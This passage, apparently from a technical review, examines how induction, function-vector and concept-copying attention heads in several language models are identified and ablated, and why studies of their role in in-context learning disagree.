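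Crosbie and Shutova also tested whether the heads work by the attention pattern that the score measures. In those heads, they blocked each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. In Llama-3-8B, blocking the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy on the repetition task to 65.3%, while switching them off lowered it to 59.7%. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the top 3% lowered accuracy to 61.2%, while switching them off lowered it only to 72.5%. A blocked head still writes an output based on the wrong tokens, which may be worse than writing an average. These results suggest that the heads depend on attending to the blocked tokens. But those tokens include the example labels, so a head that reads the labels for another purpose would lose them too.

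Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples in the prompt improve a model's performance on ordinary language tasks, compared with no examples. In Llama-3-8B, switching off the top 1% of heads removed 63.8% of this benefit on a task that involved telling subjective sentences from objective ones, while switching off random heads removed 11.8%. On a sentiment task, switching off the top heads removed 113% of the benefit, so the model did worse with examples than without. The exception was a hate-speech task, where switching off the top heads had no more effect than switching off random ones.

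The most direct test of copying is by Bajaj and colleagues, who showed eight models 500 common words in random order and then one of those words again. They measured the probability each model assigned to the word that had followed it in the list, averaged over 5,000 orders. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, this probability was 0.0042 with only the top-scoring head switched off and 0.0002 with the top 100 off. In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.043 to 0.014. Llama-3.1-8B barely copied even at the start (0.0007), so its result is not very informative. Switching off 100 random heads raised the probability in every model except the base version of Gemma-2-9B. The scores in this study are hard to explain, but ranking heads by score seems to identify ones that copy.

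### Function-vector heads

Learning from examples doesn't always require copying. If a prompt shows "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", the model has to work out that the task is to give opposites. Function-vector heads help with this because their output carries a summary of the task. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt took the following steps:

1. Average a head's output over many prompts for the same task.
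2. Shuffle the answers in the example pairs, so that the prompt no longer shows the task.
3. Insert the averaged output into the model as it reads the shuffled prompt.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

They then switched off between 1% and 20% of the heads in each of their twelve models, in order of either induction score or function-vector score, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. None of the 11 tasks they took from an earlier collection for this test had been used to find the function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads.

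That last comparison mixes induction heads with function-vector heads. In seven of the twelve models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score have no heads in common, and in the other five, only 5% to 15% of them overlap. But function-vector heads tend to be at the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, which is a rank of about 51st to 102nd in a model with 1,024 heads. Removing the top 10% by induction score therefore removes many function-vector heads too.

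Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing high-scoring induction heads then hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top 2% of induction heads still clearly hurt accuracy. In Pythia-70M, the smallest model, both kinds of head had similar effects. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how well a model of several billion parameters learns from examples on these tasks.

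Many function-vector heads have high induction scores earlier in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. A count of induction heads at a checkpoint between those steps would include many heads that later become function-vector heads.

### Why the two ablation studies disagree

Yin and Steinhardt mainly attribute the larger role that earlier work gave induction heads to the choice of metric. Olsson and colleagues measured the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. When Yin and Steinhardt used this metric, their results reversed in models above 345 million parameters, and removing induction heads changed the difference more than removing function-vector heads did. The gap between the two effects narrowed as models grew. The choice of metric explains the disagreement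 with Olsson and colleagues but not the one with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured accuracy on tasks with examples.

Overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads probably explains only part of the effect of removing induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova removed about 10 and about 31 of the top-ranked induction heads in Llama-3-8B. If the model's function-vector heads rank between 51st and 102nd on induction, as is typical of the models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, most of them would not have been removed. A few could be among the top 31, but Crosbie and Shutova didn't check for them.

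The difference in tasks seems to be a better explanation. The labels "Foo" and "Bar" mean nothing by themselves, so the model has to take the right one from the prompt. The highest-scoring head in Llama-3-8B, L15H30, does this in one example. At the end of the prompt it attends mainly to earlier labels, most of all to the correct one. In the tasks that Yin and Steinhardt use, the target output is generally not in the prompt, so a head that only copies can't supply it. Their comparison heads are also a random sample, while Crosbie and Shutova matched theirs by layer.

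Both findings can therefore be right, with induction heads important when the answer is in the prompt and function-vector heads important when the model has to produce it. Neither study tested this directly by running both sets of tasks on one model, with and without sparing the function-vector heads.

### Heads that copy whole words

An induction score can also misjudge heads other than function-vector heads. Many words consist of several tokens, and a model can copy them token by token or as a unit. Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy the unit, using words like "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Their causal test for token copying inserts one head's output into a corrupted prompt. To adapt it, they put "waxwing" after the first random block and ended the prompt with "w" after the second. If inserting a head's output from just before that last "w" raised the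 probability of "ax" one position later, the head must have carried information beyond the next token.

The heads that do this, which they call concept induction heads, are mostly in early to middle layers. They attend to the last token of the coming word ("wing"), where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word, while ordinary induction heads attend to the first ("w"). The two causal scores are uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other three models. A prefix-matching test on random tokens contains no words for concept heads to copy. One of these heads in Llama-2-7B, L13H23, has a prefix-matching score of about 0.20, which is below the usual cutoff of 0.3 even though Feucht and colleagues use a version of the score that tends to give high values.

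Ablation confirmed the difference. Each prompt contained a list of ten words followed by a second list for the model to complete, which was a translation, a list of synonyms or antonyms, or an exact copy. In Llama-2-7B, switching off the top token-copying heads destroyed the copying of random tokens but left translation intact. Switching off the top concept heads damaged performance on the translation, synonym and antonym tasks but not on exact copying. Either set of heads was enough to copy English words. The result was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

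With 32 token-copying heads switched off, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated word for word, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Both models could still reproduce the meaning but not the exact wording. A count of high-scoring heads therefore covers only token copying, which is one of at least two ways these models copy.

Concept heads also overlap with function-vector heads. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also has by far the highest function-vector score, although the two scores correlate only weakly across heads. Feucht and colleagues separated the two roles by moving head outputs between translation prompts. When they moved concept-head outputs from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese prompt, Llama-2-7B produced the first prompt's word, but in Chinese. Moving the outputs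 of function-vector heads instead changed the output language and kept the word's meaning.

### When several earlier matches compete

A block that appears twice gives each token only one earlier match, so the score can't show which match a head would choose if there were several. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied five induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and compared where the heads attended:

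| Head in layer 15 | Where it attends |
|---|---|
| Head 1 | Mostly the latest repetition |
| Head 4 | All repetitions about equally |
| Head 6 | Mostly the first repetition |
| Head 7 | All repetitions, including the tokens around the target |

Repeating the block four times wouldn't show the difference between the first three heads, because that version of the score adds up the attention to all earlier matches.

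The heads also differ in how they treat misleading matches. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. The researchers then mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase in random order, so that the same token had a different successor in each version. After three repetitions, head 7 attended mainly to successors from the matching version, so it must use earlier tokens as well as the current one. The study doesn't switch any heads off, so it doesn't show how much each head contributes to the prediction.

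### Behaviour and mechanism

A high prefix-matching score doesn't show how a head finds its target or what the model does with its output. Crosbie and Shutova treat the score only as a proxy, and they leave open whether grouped-query attention changes the underlying circuit.

In GPT-2 small, heads that score high on both prefix matching and copying can do different jobs at different stages of the same task. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the model handles sentences with two names in 2023, and four of the heads they assigned a role were in the top 10% on both scores. Two of them, L5H5 and L6H9, detect that a name has come up before and affect the answer only through later heads. The other two, L9H6 and L9H9, attend to the correct name and copy it into the prediction. A survey that used both scores would count all four as induction heads.

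### Attention in novels

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured how often heads use induction in ordinary prose by recording the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of the attention went to attention sinks, defined broadly to include newlines and the start of each passage. Of the rest, 1.7% went to the token after the last occurrence of the current token, and another 1.7% went to similar targets identified from the model's internal state instead of the token itself. Half of the remaining attention stayed within the nearest 64 tokens.

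Few heads specialise in any one of these patterns. For the median head, the most common pattern accounts for 23% of its attention outside the sinks. At most 43 heads, or about 4%, attend to induction targets more than to anything else. The true number is probably lower, because the 43 include heads that favour other patterns, such as numbers or the start of a sentence.

Oskin also compared each head's attention to induction targets with its average attention at the same distance. In 107 heads, attention to the target is at least three times that average, and 101 of these heads attend more strongly when the match is longer than one token. This is a much looser test than requiring a score of 0.3. L18H0, the strongest of the 13 heads whose values he lists, puts only about half of its non-sink attention on induction targets. L18H2 puts 31% there, L20H6 puts 16%, and the other ten put less than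 10%.

These 13 heads, all in layers 15 to 22, are the most consistent at reading from earlier occurrences of the current word. To test whether the occurrences they attend to help predict the next token, Oskin wrote a rule that copies whatever followed the occurrence that a group of 16 such heads attended to. Adding the rule to a simple forecaster based on word statistics raised the forecaster's agreement with the model's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. Always copying from the latest occurrence raised it by 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the best rule that used only the text raised it by just under 1 point.

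The heads therefore use something besides recency and the length of the match. In about a tenth of the cases where a rule that picks the longest match made a prediction, the heads were right and the rule was wrong. In about four-fifths of those cases, the token before the occurrence the heads chose differed from the token before the current one. For example, after "said the", the heads pointed to "said my convict to the sergeant" hundreds of tokens earlier, and the next word was again "sergeant".

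Some of these heads would also score low on prefix matching. L15H21, for example, behaves mostly like a duplicate-token head. It attends to the earlier copy of the current token 16 times as much as expected, but to the token after that copy only twice as much as expected. Oskin didn't switch off any heads for this part of the study, so his evidence that they do the copying comes only from attention and prediction. Novels also repeat less than code or legal text, where induction targets may receive a larger share.

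### Heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Case studies of single heads reveal differences that induction scores miss. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for examining attention heads and use it on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. They measure the induction score on ordinary text instead of random tokens and find induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely.

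One of these looser heads finds rhymes. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't appeared before. Luger and colleagues broke down the head's attention into the features that the model detects at each position, and found that the query encodes an "ee" sound at the end of a line and the key encodes a line break after such a sound. As in literal induction, the head then raises the probability of the token it attends to, here a line break. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, or "aunt" with "uncle". An induction score counts only exact token matches, even on ordinary text, so it misses these looser matches.

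A second head does three unrelated things. It links the two halves of a year such as 1776 (which the model reads as "1" and "776"), the parts of long words, and successive line breaks. Earlier work had studied only its response to line breaks. A head that passes a test on random tokens could likewise have other functions that the test doesn't trigger.

Even a clean result on artificial text may describe only part of what a head does. Luger and colleagues found a head that seems to attend to the odd one out. They tested it on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended most strongly from the country's name to the foreign city. In ordinary text, many of the head's strongest responses don't fit this description, and some don't involve places at all.

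The last case may explain why so many more heads in OPT-66B copy than match prefixes. Earlier work had found a head that picks the right answer to multiple-choice questions. In ordinary text, the same head attends to whatever the model has marked as relevant, such as the speaker about to talk in a dialogue. It copies content from that position much as an induction head does, but without needing an earlier occurrence of the current token. If OPT-66B has many heads like this, they would score high on copying and low on prefix matching. This is a conjecture, because Luger and colleagues examined only a handful of heads in a different model.
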